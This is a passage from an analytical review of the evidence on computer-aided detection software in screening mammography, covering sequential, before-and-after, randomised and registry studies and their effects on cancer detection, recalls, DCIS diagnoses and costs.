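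The radiologists seem to have used the prompts well, even though nearly all of them were false. The software placed an average of 2.8 prompts on each woman's films, or some 36,000 in all. With the prompts, the radiologists recalled about 154 more women, and roughly one in 19 of these additional recalls found a cancer, compared with one in 20 of the recalls they made unaided.

But the 19.5% gain is based on only eight women. Allowing for chance, the count could plausibly have been anywhere from about 3 to 16, or a gain of 8% to 38%. All eight cancers were stage 0 (DCIS, some of which is harmless) or stage I, and most appeared as small clusters of microcalcifications.

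Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, raised a different problem when Freer presented the results in November 2000. AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography* reported his concern that the radiologists, knowing the software was good at finding calcifications, might have paid less attention to them on the first reading. Suppose 50 women have cancer and a radiologist reading carefully would find 42 of them. Relying on the software, the same radiologist reads faster and finds 38, then six more from the prompts, for a total of 44. A sequential study would report a 16% gain, but the gain over a careful unaided reading is only 5%.

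Conversely, radiologists who know that researchers will publish their misses may read more carefully than usual, which leaves the software less to add. Nishikawa described both biases at a conference in 2011 and said that nobody could tell from the published studies which one was affecting the results, according to AuntMinnie (2011).

Other clinics that used sequential reading found smaller gains. AuntMinnie's *Paper* covered R2's announcement that radiologists at Stanford had screened 8,682 women and found 7.4% more cancers with ImageChecker. The increase was probably two cancers, since going from 27 to 29 is a 7.4% rise. In a busy community practice described in AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice*, radiologists credited CAD with nine of 341 cancers, a gain of 3%, and six of the nine were DCIS. The recall rate rose from 5.8% before CAD to 6.5% afterwards.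 If CAD caused the whole rise, it led to about 80 additional recalls for each additional cancer, four times as many as in Plano.

### No change in Pittsburgh

In February 2004 Gur and colleagues published a before-and-after comparison from an academic practice at the University of Pittsburgh. Its 24 radiologists read 56,432 screening mammograms without CAD and 59,139 with it. They found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 mammograms without CAD and 3.55 with it, a rise of 1.7%. The recall rate was 11.39% without CAD and 11.40% with it. HealthDay (2004) reported that the researchers wanted further work on whether CAD saves lives and is worth its cost.

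The result is compatible with Plano, although the two appear to conflict. The 95% confidence interval for the change in detection ran from a fall of 11% to a rise of 19%. A true gain of about 10% would fit both studies.

A before-and-after comparison lets radiologists read mammograms as they usually do, but other things change along with the software. Radiologists gain experience or leave. The women screened one year may be older than those screened in another, or more of them may be having their first mammogram, when there are more undetected cancers to find.

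CAD also changes how many cancers there are to find. In an example from Nishikawa's 2011 talk, 100 new cancers become detectable each year, and radiologists miss 20 of them but find all 20 at the next year's screen. CAD then halves the number they miss.

| | New cancers | Left from last year | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before CAD | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 100 | 20 | 110 | 10 |
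| Each later year with CAD | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The number of cancers found rises for one year and then returns to 100, even though each year CAD still finds ten cancers that radiologists would have found a year later. Nishikawa concluded that researchers who use this design should ignore the detection rate and look at the size and stage of the cancers, which ought to improve. The Pittsburgh data covered about three years, so the CAD period probably lasted about 18 months. A gain of 10% in the first year and none in the next six months would average about 7%, which a study of that size could not distinguish from zero.

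His argument depends on the next screen catching every missed cancer. If half of them surface between screens instead, then by the same arithmetic the number of cancers found at screening rises from 90 to 95 per year and stays there, while interval cancers fall from ten to five. A detection rate that stays flat for years is therefore weak evidence against earlier detection in general, but better evidence that CAD is not catching the cancers that would otherwise surface between screens.

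Measuring sensitivity instead of the detection rate does not remove the problem. Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, imagines a center that finds 800 cancers in a year and misses 200 that surface before the next screen, giving a sensitivity of 80%. CAD then finds another 100, all of which a later screen would have caught. Detection rises by 12.5%, but measured sensitivity rises only to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. Without CAD, those 100 women would have counted as correctly cleared, because nobody would have known yet that they had cancer. Levman concludes that CAD was helping, but the example does not establish this. It explains how such a comparison could miss a benefit, but a useless tool would also produce a flat result.

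### Did CAD help the less practised?

Four breast-imaging specialists, Feig, Sickles and colleagues (2004), responded to the Pittsburgh study in a letter to the journal that had published it. They split the radiologists by how many mammograms they read. Gur and colleagues had already reported on the seven busiest, who each read more than 8,000 screening mammograms over three years. The detection rate for these seven had fallen from 3.61 to 3.49 per 1,000, a difference well within chance. Feig and colleagues added the other 17, whose detection rate had risen by nearly 20%. Diagnostic Imaging pointed out that this was the same gain as in Plano.

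Radiologists who read fewer mammograms plausibly overlook more cancers and so have more to gain from prompts. But the split relies on a small number of cancers. The seven busiest radiologists read at least 56,000 of the 115,571 mammograms, so the other 17 read fewer than 60,000, which included about 200 cancers. That is about 100 in each period, and two counts of that size differ by 20% through chance at least one time in five. The 17 also had more practice by the time CAD arrived, and might have improved without it.

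The split between high- and low-volume radiologists also does not explain why the Pittsburgh and Plano results differed. The two Plano radiologists were experienced, and together they read 12,860 mammograms in a year. That is about 6,400 each, more than twice the pace that put a Pittsburgh radiologist in the high-volume group. If prompts helped only radiologists who read few mammograms, there should have been no gain in Plano.

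### CADET II

In Britain, where two people read each mammogram, health officials wanted to know whether CAD could replace the second reader. Azavedo and colleagues report that in an early comparison there of 6,111 examinations, one reader with CAD found 91.5% of the known cancers and two readers found 98.4%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The recall rate was 6.1% with CAD and 5.0% with two readers.

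Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen and colleagues then ran a much larger trial, CADET II, published as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). They randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centers to double reading, to one reader with CAD, or to both, in the ratio 1:1:28. The first two groups were too small to compare. Double reading found 12 cancers among 1,152 women, and one reader with CAD found eight among 1,182, according to AuntMinnie (2008). The trial seems to have included these groups to keep the readers alert, because a reader could never be sure that anyone else would look at a given film. Nishikawa called the arrangement very clever.

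The main result came from the 28,723 women whose mammograms went through both procedures.

| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 227 | 199 | 198 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.06 | 7.02 |
| Women recalled | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Recalls that found cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

The difference in recall, about five more women per 1,000, was larger than chance would explain. Gilbert suggested that programmes using CAD have someone arbitrate doubtful cases to keep recalls down.

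CADET II had no group in which one person read without CAD, so it did not measure whether CAD helps a single reader, which American clinics needed to know. Gilbert and colleagues thought it probably does, because earlier studies had found that a second reader raises detection by 4% to 14%. If one reader with CAD does as well as two readers, CAD should raise detection by about the same amount.

That inference is reasonable but uncertain. The two procedures found nearly equal numbers of cancers, but some were different cancers: both procedures found 170, only double reading found another 29, and only the reader with CAD found another 28. With 57 cancers found by just one procedure, chance could move the difference between the totals by about 15 in either direction. One reader with CAD might actually find 8% fewer cancers than two readers do. If a second reader adds less than 8%, CAD might be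 adding nothing.

An American study published the same year did include single reading without CAD, but it was not randomized. Matthew Gromet compared 112,413 mammograms that two radiologists had read with 118,808 that one radiologist had read with CAD. Sensitivity was 81.4% for the first of the two radiologists alone, 88% for the pair, and 90.4% for one radiologist with CAD, according to CancerNetwork. Muralidhar and colleagues called the study a strong rebuttal to a large 2007 registry study that had linked CAD to lower accuracy.

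The rise in sensitivity from 81.4% to 90.4% is less impressive beside the detection rates, which were 4.12 per 1,000 for the first radiologist alone and 4.20 with CAD. Dividing each rate by its sensitivity gives the total number of known cancers, about 5.1 per 1,000 in the double-read group and 4.6 in the CAD group. Missed cancers were therefore about 0.5 per 1,000 lower with CAD, but detected cancers were only 0.08 higher. CAD can explain only the missed cancers that became detected ones, which make up about a sixth of the drop in missed cancers. The rest must come from something else, such as chance, a difference between the two groups of women, or less complete follow-up in one of them. Gromet said that a randomised study would be the best way to compare CAD with double reading.

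### The evidence in 2008

*Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (2008), by Paul Taylor and Henry Potts, pooled the studies six months before CADET II was published. They found 10 studies that compared one reader using CAD with one reader alone, and 17 that compared two readers with one. They expressed the effects as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and because detected cancers are rare, a ratio of 1.10 means about 10% more of them.

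| Compared with one reader alone | Cancer detection (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One reader with CAD | 0.96 to 1.13 | 1.09 to 1.12 |
| Two readers, with arbitration of disagreements | 1.02 to 1.15 | 0.92 to 0.96 |

For a clinic that recalls 100 women in 1,000 and finds four cancers, the CAD figures mean eight to 11 more recalls and between 0.2 fewer and 0.5 more cancers found. Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, a conference abstract of the same work, saw "strong grounds" for preferring two readers with arbitration. The recall figures support that preference, but the two intervals for detection overlap almost completely, so the pooled studies do not establish that a second person finds more cancers than CAD does.

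Nishikawa rejected Taylor and Potts's meta-analysis because it mixed before-and-after studies with sequential ones. The before-and-after studies averaged a gain of less than 2%. His own pooling of seven large sequential studies gave 9.3% more cancers and 12.4% more recalls, with the share of recalls that found cancer almost unchanged. His objection to the before-and-after studies is reasonable, but leaving them out removes the evidence least exposed to a bias he had described in 2000, in which careless first readings make the software look more useful than it is. Taylor and Potts also reported that the effect on recall varied considerably between studies, so clinics should not have trusted the precision of their narrow interval for that effect.

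Taylor, Champness and colleagues had tested film reading with and without ImageChecker's prompts as separate conditions, in a study for Britain's health technology assessment programme. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* reported no significant difference in either sensitivity or specificity. The team concluded that the case for using CAD in the national screening programme had not been made, though they allowed that readers might do better with longer practice.

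By 2008, there was enough evidence to be fairly confident that CAD raised recalls in most clinics, by about a tenth. It may also have raised early detection slightly, perhaps by 5%, but no increase at all was also plausible. Many of the additional cancers for which clinics had given details were DCIS or tiny calcifications, and none of these studies had shown that women had fewer interval cancers or lived longer. Specialists who favored CAD were more optimistic about the same evidence. Muralidhar and colleagues were confident that it would become increasingly important, partly because the United States was short of breast-imaging specialists.

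By then, American radiologists were using CAD on three quarters of Medicare screening mammograms, but no randomised trial had compared one radiologist using CAD with one working without it. Such a trial was feasible. Gilbert and colleagues' design, with one unaided reader in place of two, would have had a fair chance of detecting a 10% gain with about 30,000 women.

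## What the large registry studies found, 2007 to 2015

By 2007, no study of CAD in clinics had included more than a few hundred cancers. Measuring sensitivity in ordinary practice requires more cancers than that, and records of those radiologists miss as well as those they find. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of American mammography registries funded by the National Cancer Institute, had both. Researchers used its data for three large studies of CAD, published in 2007, 2011 and 2015, and used Medicare claims for a fourth in 2013. None of the four found that radiologists detected more invasive cancers with CAD. The 2007 study also found a large rise in false positives, but the rise was much smaller in the 2011 study and absent in the 2015 study.

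### How the Consortium counts missed cancers

Clinics in the Consortium send a registry the details of each mammogram, including the radiologist's assessment and the woman's age, breast density and time since her last screen. The registry links these details to records in the cancer registry for her state or region. If a radiologist clears a woman in March and another hospital diagnoses breast cancer in October, the linked records show a missed cancer even if her clinic never hears of the diagnosis.

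Radiologists in the United States grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS. The Consortium studies counted a mammogram as positive if the radiologist asked for more images (grade 0), called a finding suspicious (4) or highly suggestive of cancer (5), or called it probably benign (3) but wanted it checked immediately. A cancer diagnosed within a year of the mammogram counted as detected if the mammogram was positive and missed if it was negative.

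The registries cover everyday practice rather than only volunteers in a trial. New Hampshire's, for example, includes more than 85% of the state's screening mammograms. But facilities chose whether and when to buy CAD instead of being assigned it at random, so researchers had to compare facilities before and after the purchase, or users with non-users, and adjust for the differences they could observe.

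### Seven facilities, 2007

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published the first study in the New England Journal of Medicine in April 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities installed ImageChecker during those years and used it for 18 months on average.

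| | 36 facilities without CAD | Seven facilities before CAD | The same seven with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 313,259 | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Recalls that found cancer | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |
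| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 3.71 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

Specificity fell by three percentage points, which means about 30 more false positives for every 1,000 women, and biopsies rose by 19.7%. Neither change was plausibly due to chance, but the rise in cancers found, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000, easily could have been.

Fenton and colleagues also compared the areas under the ROC curves, which were 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it. If CAD had only made radiologists readier to recall women, they would have moved along the same curve, gaining sensitivity and losing specificity, and the area would not have changed. So the additional recalls seem to have found fewer cancers than the same number of extra recalls would have found if radiologists had lowered their own threshold.

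The study estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer. These estimates depend heavily on how the additional cancers are counted. The published rates reproduce them exactly if the additional cancers are calculated from the rise in sensitivity: 3.6 percentage points of the 5.5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms is about 0.2, and 31 more recalls divided by 0.2 is roughly 157. But the number of cancers found rose by only 0.05 per 1,000, which gives around 600 recalls per additional cancer. Most of the apparent gain in sensitivity came from a fall in missed cancers, from about 1.0 to 0.8 per 1,000, without a matching rise in detected cancers. The true increase in either sensitivity or detected cancers could be zero, in which case the extra recalls would have found no additional cancers.

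Even a reliable figure would not settle whether the trade was worthwhile. Robert Nishikawa, the CAD researcher who had questioned the Plano result, assigned values to correct and incorrect decisions using data from a large trial of digital mammography and concluded that CAD had a net benefit, according to *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011). Someone who weighs false alarms more heavily could reach the opposite conclusion from the same data.

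The main weakness, which Fenton and colleagues acknowledged, was that only 156 women in the CAD group had cancer, so sensitivity with CAD could have been anywhere from 77% to 89%. They calculated that settling the question would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD. Their study had about a twelfth of the CAD-read mammograms needed.

### The dispute over the 2007 study

Defenders of CAD responded the day the study appeared. Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, collected their objections and the replies from Fenton and his co-author Carl D'Orsi of Emory University.

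Andy Smith of Hologic, which by then owned R2, argued that the women at facilities with and without CAD were too different to compare. Stamatia Destounis, of a breast clinic in Rochester, New York, added that the radiologists using CAD had less experience and were reading mammograms from women at lower risk. The groups did differ in these ways. Before the seven facilities adopted CAD, 72% of women there had had a mammogram in the previous 9 to 20 months, compared with 49% at the other 36. But specificity fell within the seven facilities, where the women and radiologists were much the same before and after, and the fall remained after Fenton and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density, time since the last mammogram and radiologists' experience.

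Smith also said that almost none of the study's conclusions were statistically significant. He was right about sensitivity, but the findings on specificity, biopsies, the share of recalls that found cancer, and overall accuracy were statistically significant.

The seven facilities had recalled unusually few women before they bought CAD, so their recall rate might have risen back towards the average without it. Fenton and colleagues replied that the rate rose above the average, to 13.2% compared with 11.2% at the other facilities.

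Destounis thought the radiologists were still learning to use the prompts. Fenton replied that an 18-month learning period would itself matter. He and his colleagues had also found that leaving out each facility's first three months with CAD did not change the result, and they had seen no sign that the effect faded with time.

Leonard Berlin, a radiology chairman in Illinois, called the paper a blockbuster but accepted that the software tested was old. The researchers accepted this too, but said they knew of no study in community practice showing that newer versions did better. That was a fair reply, though it could not rule out that newer versions were better.

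The two sides disagreed more about how DCIS progresses than about the data. Stephen Feig, one of the specialists who had defended CAD after the Pittsburgh study, pointed out that DCIS had risen from 28% to 37% of detected cancers. He took this as a shift towards earlier detection because he believed most DCIS found by mammography becomes invasive. Fenton replied that many cases might grow too slowly ever to matter, or that ordinary screening might catch them at an early invasive stage.

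The fall in invasive cancer detection was not statistically significant, and chance is a more likely explanation for it than Feig's. The table seems to fit Feig's reading, because invasive detection fell by 0.35 per 1,000 while DCIS detection rose by 0.40. But CAD could have caused both changes only if much of the DCIS it helped find would otherwise have turned invasive within the 18 months or so that the facilities had been using it.

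Tommy Cupples, a radiologist and CAD researcher in South Carolina, objected that the study did not include data on the size or stage of the cancers. Fenton agreed that this needed studying.

Critics also complained that only seven facilities, with 7% of the mammograms, had used CAD, as Yee recalled four years later in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*. This is their strongest objection to the finding that specificity dropped. Only 38 radiologists worked at the seven facilities, so the margin of error may be larger than the 31,186 mammograms suggest. In the ten-reader test of MammoReader, three radiologists had accounted for nearly all the additional recalls. A few such readers among the 38 could have produced much of the drop, and seven other facilities might have had a different mix of readers.

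D'Orsi's background makes it harder to see the study as an attack by outsiders. He had co-written the Warren Burhenne study of missed cancers, been a paid adviser to R2 and held a stake in the company. He blamed the lost accuracy on the number of false prompts. He told radiologists to read each mammogram fully before looking at the prompts, and never to dismiss a suspicious finding just because the software had not marked it.

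### 1.6 million mammograms, 2011

Fenton and colleagues repeated the study with more facilities and later years, partly to answer these objections. They used 1.6 million mammograms from more than 680,000 women at 90 facilities in seven states between 1998 and 2006 (Yee, 2011, *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*). Twenty-five facilities adopted CAD and used it for more than two years on average. The number of women with cancer in the CAD group rose from 156 to 1,013, according to NEJM Clinician, which also gives the specificity and recall rates below. The other figures come from Yee.

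| At the facilities that adopted CAD | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Women recalled | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 mammograms | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Invasive cancers at stage I | 60% | 58% |
| Average size of invasive cancers | 18.6 mm | 19.4 mm |
| Invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes | 73% | 74% |

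In the 2011 study, specificity fell by half a percentage point, which means five more false positives per 1,000 women, compared with 30 in the 2007 study. The fall was still larger than chance would explain in so large a sample. The 2011 estimate deserves more trust because it draws on more than three times as many facilities with CAD. The few facilities in the 2007 study were probably unrepresentative.

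CAD probably did not cause the drop in invasive cancers found. The number of cancers radiologists find equals the number present multiplied by sensitivity, and sensitivity did not fall at these facilities. Levman found a gain of 1.4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. If radiologists found fewer cancers without missing a larger share of them, the women they screened must have had fewer.

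Tumor size and stage matter more than the detection rate, and Nishikawa had said a before-and-after study should look at them instead. Neither improved with CAD. Stage I cancers became slightly less common, and stage III cancers rose slightly, from 6% to 9% of invasive cancers.

A small benefit could still have gone undetected. Perhaps 750 of the 1,013 cancers with CAD were invasive, and in a group that size chance alone can move the share at stage I by about four percentage points. If CAD found one cancer in ten a year sooner, the share might rise by only two or three points, because many of those cancers would still have been stage I a year later.

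Levman's objection to comparing measured sensitivities applies to both Fenton studies. If the objection is right, both substantially understated the gain from CAD. But Levman also considers tumor size and stage suitable measures, and the 2011 study's results on those measures don't support the idea that CAD had a benefit the sensitivity comparisons missed.

The new study, like the old one, evaluated dated technology. *Computer aided detection does not improve mammogram accuracy*, published by ecancer, notes that all the mammograms were on film, and the most recent were five years old. Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, told Yee that the results reflected the best technology of the time but that CAD had improved a great deal since. Bonnie Rush, a breast-imaging consultant in San Diego, said that current software made fewer false prompts, and she wished the study had identified which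 systems the facilities used.

These objections are weaker because the favourable studies did not use newer equipment. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that Matthew Gromet's comparison of CAD with double reading also used film and two versions of ImageChecker. Old software therefore cannot fully explain why Fenton's results were worse than Gromet's. Differences in how the radiologists used it could be part of the reason. Fenton suggested that doctors in daily practice may follow the instructions less strictly than those working to a study protocol.

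Donald Berry, a statistician at MD Anderson Cancer Center, wrote the editorial that accompanied the 2011 study. He accepted that CAD might improve but wanted that work done in experiments, not in the routine care of millions of women.

### Medicare patients, 2013

CAD had its best result for cancer stage at diagnosis in the one study that did not use the Consortium's data. Fenton and colleagues used Medicare claims linked to cancer registries to study 163,099 women aged 67 to 89, who had 409,459 mammograms from 2001 to 2006, when CAD spread most quickly. They compared women whose mammograms were read with CAD to those whose mammograms were not. Yee, in *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, gives the results as odds ratios adjusted for differences between the groups.

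| Outcome | Odds with CAD, compared with 1 without |
|---|---|
| DCIS | 1.17 |
| Stage I invasive cancer | 1.06 |
| Stage II to IV invasive cancer | 0.92 |
| Further diagnostic mammograms | 1.28 |
| Breast ultrasound | 1.07 |
| Biopsy | 1.10 |

The total number of invasive cancers did not differ, but more were at stage I and fewer were at later stages. Nishikawa had said a useful tool would produce this pattern. About 57 of every 100 invasive cancers must have been at stage I without CAD for the two ratios to leave the total unchanged, close to the 60% in the 2011 study. CAD would then have moved three or four in every 100 from a later stage to stage I.

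It is uncertain whether CAD led to cancers being found at earlier stages. The 2013 study compared women at different facilities, and women who are screened regularly tend to have their cancers found earlier with or without software. In the 2007 study, the facilities that bought CAD had many more of these women. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for such differences in the 2013 study, but claims records describe patients less fully than mammography registries do. The 2011 study compared the same facilities before and after they adopted CAD, which removes much of this problem, and cancers there were found at slightly later stages after adoption. CAD may have led to earlier detection, but the 2013 study is the only one of the four to find this benefit.

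The evidence on DCIS is more consistent. The 2013 study found a 17% increase in the odds of a DCIS diagnosis and no matching drop in invasive cancers. Some of this DCIS would have become invasive after the study ended, so a benefit could have come later. But women of this age may not live long enough to benefit. The ASCO Post quotes Fenton as saying that DCIS "progresses slowly, if at all", and he told Yee that in an 80-year-old "it's questionable whether treating DCIS will benefit her". Detecting DCIS could help a woman in her forties, because she has decades in which it might turn invasive.

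In a later research letter on the Medicare population, Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD accounted for 18.2% of diagnostic mammograms in 2009, 7.4% of breast biopsies and 11.9% of DCIS diagnoses, according to The ASCO Post's *Effect of Computer-Aided Detection in Mammography Screening on Cost and DCIS Diagnosis*. They also estimated that 4,612 more women were treated for DCIS from 2001 to 2009 than would have been without CAD.

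The percentages are calculated from the odds ratios in the table. If CAD raises the odds of DCIS by 17% and radiologists use it on 79.7% of mammograms, it accounts for 11.9% of all DCIS. The other two percentages are calculated the same way. If part of the 17% reflects differences between the facilities or their patients, the figure of 4,612 is too high.

### Digital mammograms, 2015

American radiologists in the Consortium read 5% of screening mammograms in digital form with CAD in 2003 and 83% in 2012. By then, evidence from film had become easy to dismiss. Constance Lehman, a radiologist then at Massachusetts General Hospital, and colleagues therefore studied only digital mammograms. The Hospitalist's *Computer-aided detection fails to improve mammographic accuracy* (2015) summarises the study, which covered 625,625 mammograms from 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. Of the 271 radiologists,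 82 always used CAD, 82 never did and 107 used it for some mammograms.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Women recalled | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Cancers missed per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

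The study found no rise in false positives. Recalls were slightly lower with CAD, but the difference could be due to chance. The common claim that CAD causes a large number of false alarms rests on the earlier film studies, mainly the 2007 study, and does not hold for digital mammography in these years. Better software may have produced fewer false prompts, or radiologists may have learned to ignore them.

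The study also found no benefit. The only difference in the table that chance would not readily explain is the higher rate of DCIS. After adjustment for differences between the women, the results are compatible with a sensitivity of about 80% to 88% with CAD, compared with 87% without. They are therefore compatible with a gain of one percentage point, but not with the eight points the FDA had announced in 1998.

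The study by Lehman and colleagues was far larger than the 2007 study but still smaller than Fenton and colleagues had called for. Fenton and colleagues wanted 750,000 mammograms, half read with CAD and half without, whereas Lehman and colleagues had almost four read with CAD for every one read without. Because the smaller group limits precision, the comparison was about as precise as one with 410,000 evenly split mammograms.

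Most worryingly, the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Because this compares the same radiologists, the difference can't be explained by better readers avoiding CAD. Lehman and colleagues also adjusted for the women's age, race and time since their last mammogram, and concluded that CAD may lead radiologists to miss cancers.

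They also rightly advised caution. These radiologists read 337,572 mammograms with CAD but only 45,990 without it. At the study's average cancer rate, the mammograms read without CAD would have included about 225 cancers, of which the radiologists missed about 24. At their miss rate with CAD, they would have missed about 38. The finding therefore depends on a difference of roughly 14 cancers, and it only just reached statistical significance. Some of the radiologists may also have used CAD on harder cases, but the researchers could not check this.

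A second analysis also found lower accuracy with CAD. Among the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram from a woman with cancer, the area under the relevant part of the ROC curve was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But this comparison, too, was partly between different radiologists and different women. Three quarters of the mammograms read with CAD came from women screened a year earlier, compared with 58% of those read without it. Radiologists' measured sensitivity is lower for such women, perhaps because the previous screen has already found the easier cancers. Among these women, sensitivity was 83.2% with CAD and 84.0% without, so the difference nearly disappeared. CAD may still have done harm, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that it brought no large benefit.

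Lehman and colleagues addressed several of the older objections. They studied digital mammograms, and when they repeated the analysis without each radiologist's first year of using CAD, the results did not change. They looked separately at women of different ages, breast densities and screening histories and found no group in which CAD clearly improved radiologists' accuracy.

Some radiologists still objected that manufacturers had first developed CAD for film, according to *Computer-Aided Detection May Not Improve Breast Cancer Screening*. The newest mammograms were also six years old at publication, so critics could still complain that the software was outdated. They could say the same of any study that follows patients and takes years to publish, if the manufacturer keeps releasing new versions. A clinic deciding in 2015 could reasonably ask for evidence that the new version was better,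 but the registries had none.

The objection about cancers found a year early also remains partly unanswered. Lehman and colleagues counted missed cancers that surfaced within a year, and after adjustment CAD could have reduced these by at most 13%. That is fairly good evidence that it was not preventing many interval cancers. But they did not measure tumour size or stage, so they could not test whether CAD led to earlier detection of cancers that the next screen would have caught.

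### Deaths from breast cancer

None of the four studies measured deaths from breast cancer. They followed women for about a year after each mammogram, which was too short for a difference in deaths to appear. Ferris Hall of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, who wrote the editorial on the 2007 study, called mortality the gold standard and recommended larger controlled studies that would measure it. He also expected new technology to make such studies outdated before they finished, because it had taken two or three decades to prove that mammography itself saved lives.

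Without data on deaths, researchers had to infer CAD's effect on mortality from the kinds of cancer found. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* quotes Fenton and colleagues, who wrote in 2011 that CAD "may have little or no impact on breast cancer mortality", because a reduction in deaths may depend on finding invasive cancer sooner. Their argument is sound if the 2011 figures on cancer stage are right, but a small reduction in deaths is plausible if the 2013 figures are right, at least among older women.

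The studies also had no record of individual prompts. Researchers knew whether a facility or radiologist was using CAD, but not which places it had marked or how the radiologist responded, so they could measure only the combined result of software and reader. They did not measure reading time either, though Lehman and colleagues thought CAD might speed up the search for faint calcifications.

### What CAD cost

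The published estimates of the cost range from $30 million to $550 million a year, mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 study | $550 million a year | Fees and tests after recalls, if every American clinic used CAD |
| 2010 study that Yee cites | Over $30 million a year | Medicare's direct payments |
| Fenton's research letter | $279 million in nine years | Medicare's fees, further tests and DCIS treatment, 2001 to 2009 |
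| Fenton's research letter | Over $67 million a year | The same, if radiologists used CAD on every Medicare screen |
| 2015 study | Over $400 million a year | Fees from all insurers |

The $550 million would have added 18% to the national cost of screening mammography. That estimate is probably too high, because it includes the cost of following up a large increase in recalls that later studies did not find.

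The 2015 figure avoids that problem by counting only fees. By then Medicare was paying about $7 for each use of CAD, and many private insurers were paying more than $20. The FDA estimated that American women had 38.8 million mammograms a year. In the Consortium's records, about 80% of mammograms were for screening, and 83% of those were digital and read with CAD. That makes about 26 million uses, so $400 million works out to an average of $15.50 per use, which is plausible if private insurers covered about two thirds of the uses. Some doctors thought the total was too low.

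The Medicare estimate for 2001 to 2009 consisted of $163 million in fees, $54 million for further tests and procedures, and $62 million for DCIS treatment. The amounts for tests, procedures, and treatment rest on the same assumption as the figure of 4,612 women, that CAD caused all the additional care. The fees, which were more than half of the total, do not depend on that assumption.

Lehman and colleagues concluded that CAD merited no payment beyond the price of the mammogram. In a commentary published with their study, Fenton asked Congress to rescind Medicare coverage of CAD. Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD fifteen months later.

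## Why prompts that found cancers did not improve readings

CAD marked most cancers, but the registry studies found no increase in the invasive cancers radiologists detected with it. The registries did not record individual prompts, so the proposed explanations draw on arithmetic and on experiments in which researchers knew where each prompt appeared and what the reader then decided.

### One prompt in 430

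According to the MammoReader review that Innolitics reproduces, the software placed an average of 3.32 prompts on the films of a woman without cancer. For a woman with cancer, it placed an average of 1.53 prompts on the cancer, which can show on more than one image, and 2.32 elsewhere.

| Among 1,000 women | Prompts on a cancer | Prompts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 5 with cancer | 7.7 | 11.6 |
| 995 without cancer | 0 | 3,303 |
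| Total | 7.7 | 3,315 |

In a screening clinic, about one prompt in 430 points to a cancer, compared with 40% of prompts in the company's tests of the same software on women with cancer. The share is lower in the clinic because nearly all the women screened there are healthy.

The figure of one in 430 overstates how often a prompt helps, because radiologists find most of these cancers unaided. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) starts from the most optimistic published claim, that CAD raises sensitivity by 20%. CAD would then find one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false prompts to find it. At these rates, a radiologist as busy as the two in Plano would see about six of these additional cancers a year and at least 13,000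 false prompts. Dismissing a prompt is almost always correct, and a radiologist who wrongly dismisses one may not find out for a year or more.

The ratio does not prove that prompts are useless. The Plano radiologists rejected 97.4% of their prompts, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. The additional women they recalled after seeing the prompts were as likely to have cancer as the women they recalled unaided. Radiologists can probably dismiss many false prompts at a glance.

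Prompts can also change readers' decisions substantially. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms originally judged negative, including 31 from women who later had an interval cancer. With CAD, the recall rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1% for women with cancer and from 16.9% to 23.9% for women without. Seventeen of the radiologists found more cancers, and all 19 recalled more women. But if one woman in 1,000 has a cancer of this kind, the same changes would add about 700 false positives and one detected cancer per 10,000 women screened.

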